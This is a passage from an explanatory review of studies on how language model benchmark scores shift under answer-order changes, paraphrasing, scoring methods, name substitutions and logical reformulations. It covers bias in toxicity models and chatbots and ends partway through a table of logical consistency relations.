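Leaderboards often rank models by their scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) made small changes to MMLU, and some of the 11 models they tested moved up or down by as many as eight places. In one experiment, they put the correct option in the same position in every question. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

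| Model | Original order (%) | Always A (%) | Always B (%) | Always C (%) | Always D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1 | 35.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 | 44.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.4 | 56.5 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| Yi 34B | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 |

Llama 2 7B tended to choose option A, so it scored well when the right answer was always A and no better than chance when it was always D, though the model itself had not changed. This bias was weaker in the two strongest models in the table, but their scores still varied by about 12 to 13 points with the position of the right answer.

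On multiple-choice questions, a model might prefer the letter A or whichever option comes first. Alzahrani and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by replacing the letters with rare symbols and shuffling either the symbols or the options. The models still showed preferences, but these changed unpredictably, so the researchers couldn't tell how much each cause contributed. Some other changes, such as ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely changed the rankings. The models all date from 2023, and current ones may behave quite differently.

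### Synonyms and syntax in newer models

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared changes in vocabulary with changes in syntax. They used Llama 3.3 70B to write both kinds of variant and tested 23 models, from Gemma 3 270M to Qwen3 235B, including commercial models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

To vary the vocabulary, the researchers told Llama to replace words with synonyms that fit the context, keep technical terms, and list every replacement. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, "more imperative to survival" became "more crucial to existence".

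Changing the syntax took two steps. First, a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical parts of a sentence, found which of eight transformations could apply. These included turning an active sentence into a passive one and "gave him the book" into "gave the book to him". The program chose among the possible transformations at random, and Llama then rewrote the sentence accordingly.

The researchers used MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA, a benchmark of 135 open questions about 20 medical cases. For AMEGA, a language model scores the replies against criteria based on clinical guidelines. The table gives the average loss over all 23 models.

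| Benchmark | Measure | Loss from synonyms | Loss from syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy (%) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | Word overlap with the reference answer (%) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by a statistically significant amount for every model except Gemma 3 270M, which scored below chance even on the original questions. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract understanding of language.

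The Maslow question gives a reason to doubt this. Llama changed the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", which is the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", and changed "Expectancy-value", another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit". Llama had instructions to keep technical terms, but it evidently didn't always follow them, and Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the variants. A student who knew both theories by name might also hesitate over the reworded options.

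On SQuAD, Llama had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, and synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than syntactic changes did. Part of the large gap between the two on MMLU may therefore come from replacing technical terms with synonyms. The syntactic changes were also milder, since they left subordinate clauses alone and were not supposed to replace any words. Most models in Brittlebench also lost little accuracy from paraphrases.

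#### Rankings

Kostić and colleagues found that nearly every model lost accuracy, but the models' rankings stayed almost the same. They compared the rankings before and after each change using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. On MMLU, τ was 0.98 for synonym changes and 0.99 for syntax changes. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so 0.98 means only two or three pairs changed order.

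The rankings were less stable on SQuAD (0.93 for synonyms and 0.87 for syntax) and on AMEGA (0.89 and 0.87). A τ of 0.87 corresponds to about 16 pairs of models in reversed order. The researchers call these leaderboards fragile, but many of the models were nearly tied to begin with. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, fell from eighth to twelfth on SQuAD when words were replaced with synonyms. The four models that overtook it had originally trailed it by at most 0.4 points on a score for how close an answer's meaning is to the reference.

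#### Model size and the loss on MMLU

On MMLU, larger models tended to lose more accuracy when words were replaced with synonyms. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its loss was 0.84. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67.

The MMLU result is probably due to the fact that a model only slightly better than chance has little accuracy to lose. Guessing among four options gives about 25% accuracy, so it is fairer to express each loss as a share of the accuracy above that level. The last column of the table shows this share for three model families.

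| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Loss from synonyms (points) | Loss as a share of accuracy above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2 | 8.4 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16 |

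By this measure, the largest model in each family lost about as much as the smallest, or somewhat less, so the positive correlation on MMLU is poor evidence that larger models are more fragile.

### Does the scoring cause the instability?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers, and they criticise two common scoring methods.

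The first is likelihood scoring. Without having the model write a reply, a program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, such as the letters A to D, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This works well if the model would have started its reply with a letter. But in one prompt, Hua and colleagues tell the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probability of each letter at that point may be a poor guide to which option it would go on to choose.

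The second method is rigid answer matching, in which a program compares the reply with the expected text. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", the reply gets only half credit on a measure of word overlap.

To test their argument, Hua and colleagues put the same questions into 12 templates with different instructions and layouts. They gave these prompts to seven models, including Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the answers both with the usual rules and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, giving it the question, the correct answer and the model's reply.

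On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points with likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. Rankings were also more stable with the judge. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates.

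| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The paper also reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 for the judge on these benchmarks, but those figures include three commercial models. Adding clearly stronger models raises the correlation by itself, so the four-model figures are the fairer comparison. On GPQA Diamond, the rankings still agreed only moderately.

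A judge isn't always necessary. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual scoring program recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

#### The early studies

This objection weakens the early results considerably. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, and its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points with the usual scoring to 1.8 with the judge. Sclar and colleagues mostly used likelihood scoring on models of the same generation. They found that 11% of single format changes moved accuracy by at least five points under that scoring, compared with 24% when a program checked how the reply began. Both scoring rules are open to the objection.

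Some of Mizrahi and colleagues' figures may also reflect scoring failures. They asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, which of two words rhymes with a third. It scored 8% when a comma came before the two choices and 85% when a colon did. Guessing would give about 50%, so in the 8% case the model had probably written something that the scoring script didn't accept, such as a rhyme of its own.

Alzahrani and colleagues also used likelihood scoring, but a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring rule can't explain the effect of moving the correct answer, because the template and the rule were the same whether the correct option was A or D. The model's probabilities did favour certain options, although the preference might have been weaker if the model had been able to write out an answer. The bias was smaller when the researchers scored the probability of each option's text instead of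 its letter.

#### What remains when people or judges grade the answers

Hua and colleagues asked three students to grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with each question asked using all 12 templates. The table shows how often the model was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result in all 12 templates (%) |
|---|---|---|
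| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52 |
| *All six* | – | 73 |

These figures mean that on 27% of the questions, a change of template turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. On GPQA Diamond, the share was almost half. These flips largely cancel out in the average accuracy. Hua and colleagues nevertheless take the figures as evidence that templates hardly matter.

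Some of these flips have causes other than rewording. The templates for MATH also used different worked examples, and the graders marked ambiguous replies as wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a model that is mostly guessing will be unstable under any change. Still, individual answers remained quite unstable even with human grading, which largely removes the problem of rigid matching.

The 12 templates never changed the wording of the multiple-choice questions or the order of their options, so the experiment can't show whether scoring also explains the effects of those changes. Kostić and colleagues' results suggest that scoring explains only part of the effect of synonyms. On SQuAD, synonyms lowered the average score by about 4.2 points for exact matches and 1.8 points for similarity of meaning. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because a wrong answer can get partial credit for similarity,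 but all 23 models scored lower on both. On AMEGA, where a judge scores the replies, the loss from synonyms was statistically significant for 9 of the 23 models.

Tran also gives examples in which only the question changes. They rely on likelihood scoring, but since the options and the scoring rule are the same in both versions, the edit to the question must have changed which option the model ranked highest.

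### Scores for a question and scores for a phrasing

If a model's accuracy depends heavily on the instruction, a benchmark score from a single instruction reflects both the model and that instruction. Mizrahi and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B reached 74% on a rhyming task with its best instruction but averaged only 15% across all the instructions tested. They suggest reporting different figures for different readers. A company building a product around one fixed instruction can choose the best one, so it needs to know the maximum. The average is more useful to a developer who wants to know how well a model performs with varied instructions.

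The published phrasing may also be unusually favourable. In tests of four OpenAI models on LMENTRY, the original instructions scored higher than the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. For the oldest model, davinci, the average advantage was 21 points. The models may have seen the original instructions in training, in which case part of the score reflects memory. Or the benchmark's creators may have written clearer instructions than GPT-3.5 did. Rewording questions written after the model's training would help to separate these explanations, since the model couldn't have memorised the originals.

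Paraphrases written by a language model could be easier than the wordings people actually use, in which case a test built on them would underestimate how much a model's answers change with wording. Language models tend to choose common words and standard sentence structures, and other models have learned from much the same kind of text. Their paraphrases are also likely to leave out the abbreviations, regional expressions and half-finished thoughts that people put in their questions.

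The evidence on this is indirect. Mizrahi and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Sun and colleagues that models did better on instructions they had seen in training than on paraphrases written by people. Mizrahi and colleagues used those human paraphrases for 14 BIG-bench tasks and found that results were unstable, as they were with GPT-3.5's paraphrases. The two sets of results can't be compared directly because the tasks were different.

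Model-written text can be difficult even for the model that wrote it. In Kostić and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points when synonyms it had generated replaced words in the questions. GPT-5-mini and Mistral Large, which had similar scores on the original questions, lost about as much. Replacing words with synonyms can produce phrases like "Anticipation-benefit", which neither a person nor a model would normally write. A direct comparison of human and model rewording would have both groups reword the same questions freely, check that the correct answers stay the same, and count how often the tested models' answers change for each group's versions.

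## Does changing a name change the answer?

Changing a name changes some of a model's answers. Whether that is a mistake depends on the role the name plays in the question.

| Role of the name | Example | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Label for a character | "Maria has 5 apples and buys 3 more. How many does she have?" | Yes. Any name will do. |
| Signal about a person | A job application from "Emily" or from "Lakisha" | Usually, but some names carry information that the task needs. |
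| Key to stored facts | "What is David Guetta's occupation?" | Yes, if the new name belongs to the same person. |

Even when a name such as "Donald" is only a label for a character in a story, a model may connect it with a famous politician.

### Names as labels

In the problem about Maria's apples, the name only shows which facts belong together, so the problem would be the same if Maria were called Chen. A model has to connect each name with the facts about that character, which is called binding.

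*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) tested this on 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. In 341 pairs, the researchers replaced every character's name with a random alternative. In the other 336, they rewrote the numbers in an equivalent format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5" or "60 percent" for "60%". Every quantity stayed the same, unlike in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that compares changed names with changed numbers. The table gives the share of pairs in which each of three models from 2023 and 2024 answered the original problem correctly but the changed version incorrectly. The researchers did not count changes from wrong to right.

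| Model | Names changed (%) | Number format changed (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 28.8 |

The figures are consistent only if the percentages are shares of all pairs, including those where the model got the original question wrong. Mistral failed on 93 of the 341 name pairs and 212 of the 336 number pairs, or 305 in total, which is 45.1% of all 677 pairs.

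Mistral must have answered at least 63.1% of the original questions in the number group correctly, and at most 36.9% of the rewritten ones, because an answer can go from right to wrong only if it was right at first. Han and colleagues don't report its accuracy on the originals. If it was 70%, Mistral failed nine out of ten of the problems it could solve when "$5" became "5 dollars". That is hard to believe, and rigid answer matching may explain some of the failures, for example if the scoring program rejected replies that ended in "5 dollars".

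The results for names are less extreme. They don't include answers that changed from wrong to right, so they don't show whether new names made the models less accurate.

#### Looking inside the models

Han and colleagues also looked for where in each model the two versions of a question begin to produce different results. The models have 28 or 32 layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the internal state at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. The researchers recorded the first layer at which the top prediction differed between the original and the changed question.

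The first differing layer came earlier in pairs where the answer went from right to wrong. In Mistral, it averaged 9.1 for those pairs and 11.6 for the rest. The gap was 1.7 layers in Llama and 2.3 in Qwen. All three gaps were statistically significant, but the first differing layer is of little use for predicting which answers will change. It scored between 0.54 and 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

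The researchers also measured whether the difference grows from layer to layer. Let Δₗ be the difference between the two provisional predictions at layer l, and let l₀ be the first layer at which the top predictions differ. Their index is the share of layers from l₀ onwards at which Δₗ₊₁ is larger than Δₗ. It predicted failures somewhat better in Mistral (0.68) and Llama (0.59), and slightly worse in Qwen (0.56).

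Han and colleagues then used activation patching to look for the causes of 60 failures in each model. As in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with typos, they copied part of the model's internal state from its run on the original question into its run on the changed one. If this restores the right answer, that part was probably involved in the error. They did this one layer at a time, at the tokens that differed. Patching restored the right answer in 43 of Llama's 60 failures, 3 of Mistral's and none of Qwen's. They conclude that the failures are localized in Llama, distributed across layers in Mistral, and "entangled" in Qwen.

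Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation. They switched off one component of a layer at a time. In Llama, switching off a layer's feed-forward component, which processes each token separately, restored the right answer in 46 of the 60 failures, more than patching did. In Qwen, it did so in 29 of 60, although patching had restored none. Switching off a component gives the model no information about the original question, so many of these answers were probably so close to a tipping point that disturbing one of about thirty layers was enough to change them. Switching off the same components on questions that the model answered correctly in both forms would show how often this also makes right answers wrong.

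The researchers acknowledge that they analysed only the point where the model gives its answer, although the error may arise earlier, in the reasoning it writes first.

Finally, they tried to repair the failures by adding a correction to the models' internal states. This fixed 12.2% of the failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. They take this as support for their three categories, since localized failures should be the easiest to fix. But each category contains only one model, so any other difference between the models could also explain the ranking. The gap between Llama (27 of 222) and Qwen (14 of 195) is also small enough to be due to chance.

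#### Renaming the cast of a television drama

Newer and much larger models can also lose accuracy when characters get new names. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about veiled insults in the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant so quickly. Everyone present knows that the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark implies that the child isn't his. The model has to choose the correct account of what the speaker meant or what a listener privately concluded.

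For 508 of these questions, the researchers made two new versions, each with a different set of names for the characters. They kept the dialogue and the characters' ranks and relationships, and ran the models with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Original names (%) | New names, set A (%) | New names, set B (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9 | 58.1 | 58.3 | −9.7 |
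| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8 | 56.7 | 59.8 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5 | 52.4 | 53.0 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on this drama | 63.4 | 64.2 | 64.0 | +0.7 |

If a fifth of the answers flipped, the margin of error for one set of names would be about 4 points, so the smaller losses could be partly chance. But all four models without the special training lost accuracy with both sets of names, so chance alone is a less likely explanation.

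The models may have scored lower with the new names because they had learned about the plot from their training data and the original names helped them recall it. The losses therefore don't necessarily mean that the models bind names poorly. If recall explains why Qwen3.8-Max lost almost 10 points, its score with the new names is the better measure of how well it understands the dialogue.

The specially trained version of Qwen3-8B kept its accuracy when the names changed, even though its training questions were about the same characters under their original names. Those questions included explanations based on an expert's commentary about what each speaker meant and who understood it. The explanations may have taught the model to rely more on the dialogue and less on the names.

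### Names as signals

A name can affect how a model judges a text or a person. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) gives an example from a model that rates the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. The model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69.

CheckList's name tests swapped ordinary names, but Prabhakaran and colleagues used the names of controversial celebrities. They took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a "he" or "she" in each comment with each name in turn. Let f(x) be the score of the original comment x, and f(xₙ) its score with the name n. They defined four measures:

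- Score sensitivity is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments. It shows whether one particular name raises or lowers the scores.
- Score deviation is the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names, averaged over comments.
- Score range is the highest f(xₙ) minus the lowest, averaged over comments.
- Label distance applies when a website labels every comment above some threshold as toxic. If A is the set of comments labelled toxic in their original form and B is the set labelled toxic with the name, the distance is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, averaged over names.

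The average score range was 0.10 to 0.12 for the toxicity model and 0.36 to 0.42 for a model that rates sentiment. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names. However, the sentiment model's scale runs from −1 to +1, which is twice as wide as the toxicity model's. As a share of the scale, the ranges are 10% to 12% for toxicity and 18% to 21% for sentiment, so they differ by less than a factor of two. A score range also tends to grow as more names are tested, just as the spread across prompt formats grows with the number of formats.

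Individual names had small average effects on toxicity scores, from a rise of just over 0.03 to a fall of almost 0.02. But small shifts can move comments across a threshold. The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold.

The distance counts comments that gained the toxic label as well as those that lost it, so a distance of up to 0.4 doesn't mean that up to 40% of the toxic comments lost their label. Suppose the model labels 100 comments as toxic in their original form and 100 with a certain name, and 80 comments are in both sets. The two sets together contain 120 comments, so the distance is 1 − 80/120, or about 0.33, but only 20 of the original 100 comments lost their label, while 20 others gained it.

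Some of these changes may be right. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. They argue that such cases matter less when a test averages over many varied comments. Their argument seems reasonable for "I hate …", where the name doesn't affect how hateful the sentence is. It's less convincing for comments about politics, where replacing "he" with the name of a controversial politician can change what the comment means.

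They also suggest that people who can't retrain a model average its scores for a comment over many names. This would remove the difference in score between Rihanna and Justin Timberlake, but also between Hitler and Gandhi.

#### People who share a famous name

A famous person's reputation can also affect how a model treats strangers with the same first name. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the text "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald". The model's most likely next word was "Trump", at 34.1%. When the text began "A new report from CNN says that Donald", the probability of "Trump" was 99.0%.

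The researchers then had several models complete sentences such as "Donald is a" and used another program to rate how negative the results were. For GPT-2 XL, the average negativity score across all names was 0.331, with a standard deviation of 0.077. Donald scored 0.546, almost three standard deviations above the average. Fame can't be the only cause, because the most negative name was Alice, at 0.620.

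The training text clearly affects how a model treats names. Across four kinds of prompt, GPT-2 XL, which was trained on web pages, completed the first names of people in the news with their surnames 44.7% of the time. The original GPT, which was trained on fiction, did so 5.3% of the time.

These associations can affect a model's predictions even when names should only be labels. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short question templates with places for two names, and counted how often swapping the names changed a model's prediction. A large version of RoBERTa trained on SQuAD changed its prediction in 9.8% of cases, and in 34.6% of those involving the name Hillary. The same model trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which person or thing a sentence refers to, did so in only 2.5% of cases. When it was trained on reading-comprehension exams before Winogrande, the figure was 0.2%. Shwartz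 and colleagues suggest that Winogrande helps because it contains many names that refer to nobody in particular. The difference between the tasks may also explain part of the gap.

#### Job applicants and chatbot users

Social scientists used name swaps long before anyone applied them to language models. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications. Those with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg had a 50% higher callback rate than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

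*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites some studies in which language models reproduced or amplified human biases, and others in which the models' biases were inconsistent with human ones or even opposed to them. A test designed to detect bias in favour of only one group could therefore miss a real effect.

Eloundou and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, studied the user's name instead of a job applicant's. ChatGPT can store a user's name and take it into account in later conversations. The researchers took the first messages from real conversations and generated new replies to each as if the user had a different name. They covered about 1.1 million messages, 66 kinds of task and six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. They used 30 names to compare men and women, and 320 names to compare Asian, Black, Hispanic and white users.

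The first test checked whether some users got worse replies. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o-mini's replies for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and the ratings showed no statistically significant differences by gender or race.

Next, they looked for harmful stereotypes, such as a model advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. One such pair of replies doesn't establish a pattern, because the model might give the opposite advice next time. So the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes (John a nurse, Mary a doctor) from the rate of ordinary ones. If names made no difference, the two rates would be equal on average.

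For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% in random English conversations for every model, but it was higher when users asked for open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, reached more than 2% when asked to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Across tasks, reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as ordinary ones, so the names had a real but small effect.

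The effect also depends on details other than the name. When one user asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, the name affected how often ChatGPT chose each meaning. The difference between the names disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". For GPT-4o-mini, harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from the user's saved instructions.

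Training made a larger difference. In four models, the harmful stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times more common before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, when developers reward the replies they prefer.

GPT-4o also judged which replies contained stereotypes, so the results depend on how accurate its judgements were. On sets of 50 pairs of replies, its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for gender, but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white users. This makes the finding that racial stereotypes were rarer than gender stereotypes less certain. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the exact experiment because the conversations are private.

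These low rates don't show that a model would treat job applicants fairly. Most chats don't involve choosing between people, but an employer who interviews only the top few applicants may reject someone over a tiny difference in scores, just as a small change in score can move a comment across a toxicity threshold. The study also misses any bias that depends on how people write or what they ask about, because all the users in a comparison send the same message.

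A chatbot can also reasonably let a name affect its reply, for example by using it to address the user or fill in a form. Suggesting an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name is more doubtful, and it was one of the few cases where racial stereotypes got relatively high ratings. Eloundou and colleagues note that some people might like such suggestions, but that a name doesn't reliably indicate anyone's background.

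### Names as keys to stored facts

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that models that can answer a question about a person often fail when the question uses another of that person's names. For example, Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta was a DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about "Jack Back", one of his pseudonyms.

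The alternative names came from Wikipedia, where a page called "NYT", for example, redirects to the article on *The New York Times*. A first experiment with Pythia-12B compared 14,489 pairs of questions that differed only in the name.

| | Right with article title | Wrong with article title |
|---|---|---|
| Right with alternative name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong with alternative name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

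The flip rate was 23.7%, but the questions counted include many that the model couldn't answer under either name. Of the 7,106 questions it answered correctly with the article title, it got about 40% wrong with the alternative name. It answered another 608 correctly only with the alternative name. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since a model that knows nothing about someone can still guess that they are an actor.

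The researchers then built a larger set from 14,672 facts and tested 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Qwen 3. None was fully consistent, although larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones in the same family. Spelling variants such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee" made the least difference. Misspellings and other common errors made more, and alternative names and abbreviations made the most. Initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult, while long versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they share some of its words.

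Some of these failures are excusable. A person who has never heard that Jack Back is David Guetta couldn't answer the question either. The alternative names also include surnames, first names and short forms, which may refer to several people even though the researchers removed any that exactly matched the main name of something else in their database.

#### Is each fact stored under one name?

Nishida and colleagues examined whether models learn a fact separately for each name a person or thing has. They counted how often each name appeared in the training text, and how often the person or thing appeared under any name. If a model learned facts separately for each name, only the count for the individual name should matter.

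Pythia-12B's accuracy was more strongly correlated with the total count across a person's names than with the count for the specific name used. For alternative names, the correlation with the total count was 0.146 when the researchers held the specific name's count constant, and the correlation with the specific name's count was 0.064 when they held the total constant. For article titles, the figures were 0.148 and −0.009, so how often the title itself appeared had almost no correlation with accuracy once they had accounted for the total. Training on text about someone under one name therefore seems to help a model answer questions about them under another, but all these correlations are weak and don't establish causation.

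#### Reading comprehension

When the answer is in a passage, a model shouldn't need stored facts. If someone renames a person throughout the passage and the question, the correct answer is the new name. Yan, Xiao and colleagues tested this with people, organisations and places in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021). They replaced the names with names from other answers in the same test, real names from databases, or random letters such as "Uqlcs". The table shows how often BERT gave exactly the right answer.

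| Dataset | Original (%) | Names from other answers (%) | Names from databases (%) | Random letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

People marked the answers in the first three datasets. For SearchQA and TriviaQA, a program found passages containing the known answer, but nobody checked that each passage contained enough information to answer the question. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such data learns to rely on names. For example, it may choose "Jack Higgins" whenever a question asks for an author and his name is in the passage.

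The test questions have the same flaw. Suppose a question asks who wrote a certain novel, and the passage mentions Jack Higgins but not the novel. A model can answer if it has already learned that he wrote it. Once his name is replaced with "Uqlcs", nobody could work out the answer from the passage. Some of the large losses on SearchQA and TriviaQA therefore come from questions that the renaming made unanswerable. Yan and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same dataset, so they can't separate this effect from the effect of the training data. The much smaller losses on SQuAD are better evidence of how well BERT reads when the passage supports the answer.

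Renaming places lowered scores the most. On TriviaQA, BERT lost 36.3 points when places got new names, compared with 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations. This may be because a passage contains other clues to a place. If a program changes "France" to "Iceland" but leaves "Paris" and "the French government" alone, the passage contradicts itself.

Models with similar original scores also differed in how much they lost. On TriviaQA, RoBERTa scored 78.6% and SpanBERT, a version of BERT trained to fill in whole missing phrases, scored 79.1%. When random letters replaced the names, RoBERTa fell to 35.6% and SpanBERT to 51.9%. Both faced the same unanswerable questions, so the gap probably reflects how much each depended on familiar names.

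In *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Siro and Ajayi (2023) ran a similar test with African names, which are probably rarer in the models' training data. People's names were especially difficult, and larger models handled the new names comparatively well.

#### Drug names

Many drugs have a generic name and one or more brand names, and a patient may know only one of them. For example, Inderal is a brand of propranolol. *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) uses RABBITS, a dataset that Gallifant and colleagues designed to test whether language models handle a drug's brand and generic names the same way. The paper that introduced RABBITS describes the models in its title as "surprisingly fragile to drug names".

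Swapping a drug's brand and generic names usually doesn't change the correct answer, but sometimes it does. Wellbutrin and Zyban are both brands of bupropion, but companies sell the first for depression and the second to help people stop smoking. If a question asks what one of these brands is sold for, replacing the brand name with "bupropion" would make the answer less clear.

Generic names can also contain clues that brand names don't. Propranolol and atenolol both end in "-olol", which marks a class of drugs called beta blockers. A model could use the ending to guess what an unfamiliar drug does, and would then fail when the question used the brand name. *What's in a Name?* (2026) studies such shortcuts. Clues in names can also mislead. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that language models rely too much on names when they identify the ingredients of Chinese drugs.

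### Finding the cause of a failure

One changed answer doesn't show which role of the name caused the trouble, but a few more questions often can.

When a name is only a label, the tester can replace it with many others, including neutral ones such as "Person A". If the model makes mistakes with all kinds of names, it probably has trouble tracking which facts belong to which name. To check this, the tester should also try a change that affects neither the names nor the correct answer. If that causes just as many failures, the model's answers to those questions were unstable anyway.

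If mistakes occur mainly with certain names and shift the answer in the same direction, the model has learned an association with those names. Comparing genders or ethnic groups requires many names from each, because a single name can also suggest an age, a social class or a celebrity. Differences in the model's answers between names in the same group show how much variation to expect when neither gender nor ethnicity changes.

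If a model gives the wrong occupation for "Jack Back", the tester can add to the prompt that this is another name for David Guetta. If the model then answers correctly, it had stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it through that name. If it still fails but answers correctly about "David Guetta", it has trouble using the link between the names even when the prompt states it. If it fails with both names, it probably never learned the fact, so changing the name can't show whether its recall is stable.

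## Are a model's answers logically consistent with one another?

Models as recent as GPT-5.4 still contradict themselves, mainly when a question contains several negations or states a rule in reverse. Logical tests change the logical form of a question, unlike tests that only rename a character or reword a sentence. The rules of logic then determine how the answers to the original and changed questions must be related.

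The table lists the main relations that researchers test. In it, p, q and r are claims, ¬p is the denial of p, p → q means that q is true whenever p is, and ⇔ means that two claims are either both true or both false.

| Relation | Formula | Questions | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Exactly one of p and ¬p is true | Is it true that iron is a metal? Is it true that iron is not a metal? | One yes, one no |
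| Double negation | ¬¬p ⇔ p | Are cats mammals? Is it false that cats are not mammals? | The same |
| Symmetry | R(x, y) ⇔ R(y, x) | Is Ana married to Ben? Is Ben married to Ana? | The same |
| Implication | p → q | Is this ring made of iron? Is this ring made of metal? | If the first is yes, so is the second |
| Contraposition | (p → q) ⇔ (¬q → ¬p) | If a thing is iron, is it metal? If a thing is not metal, is it not iron? | The same |
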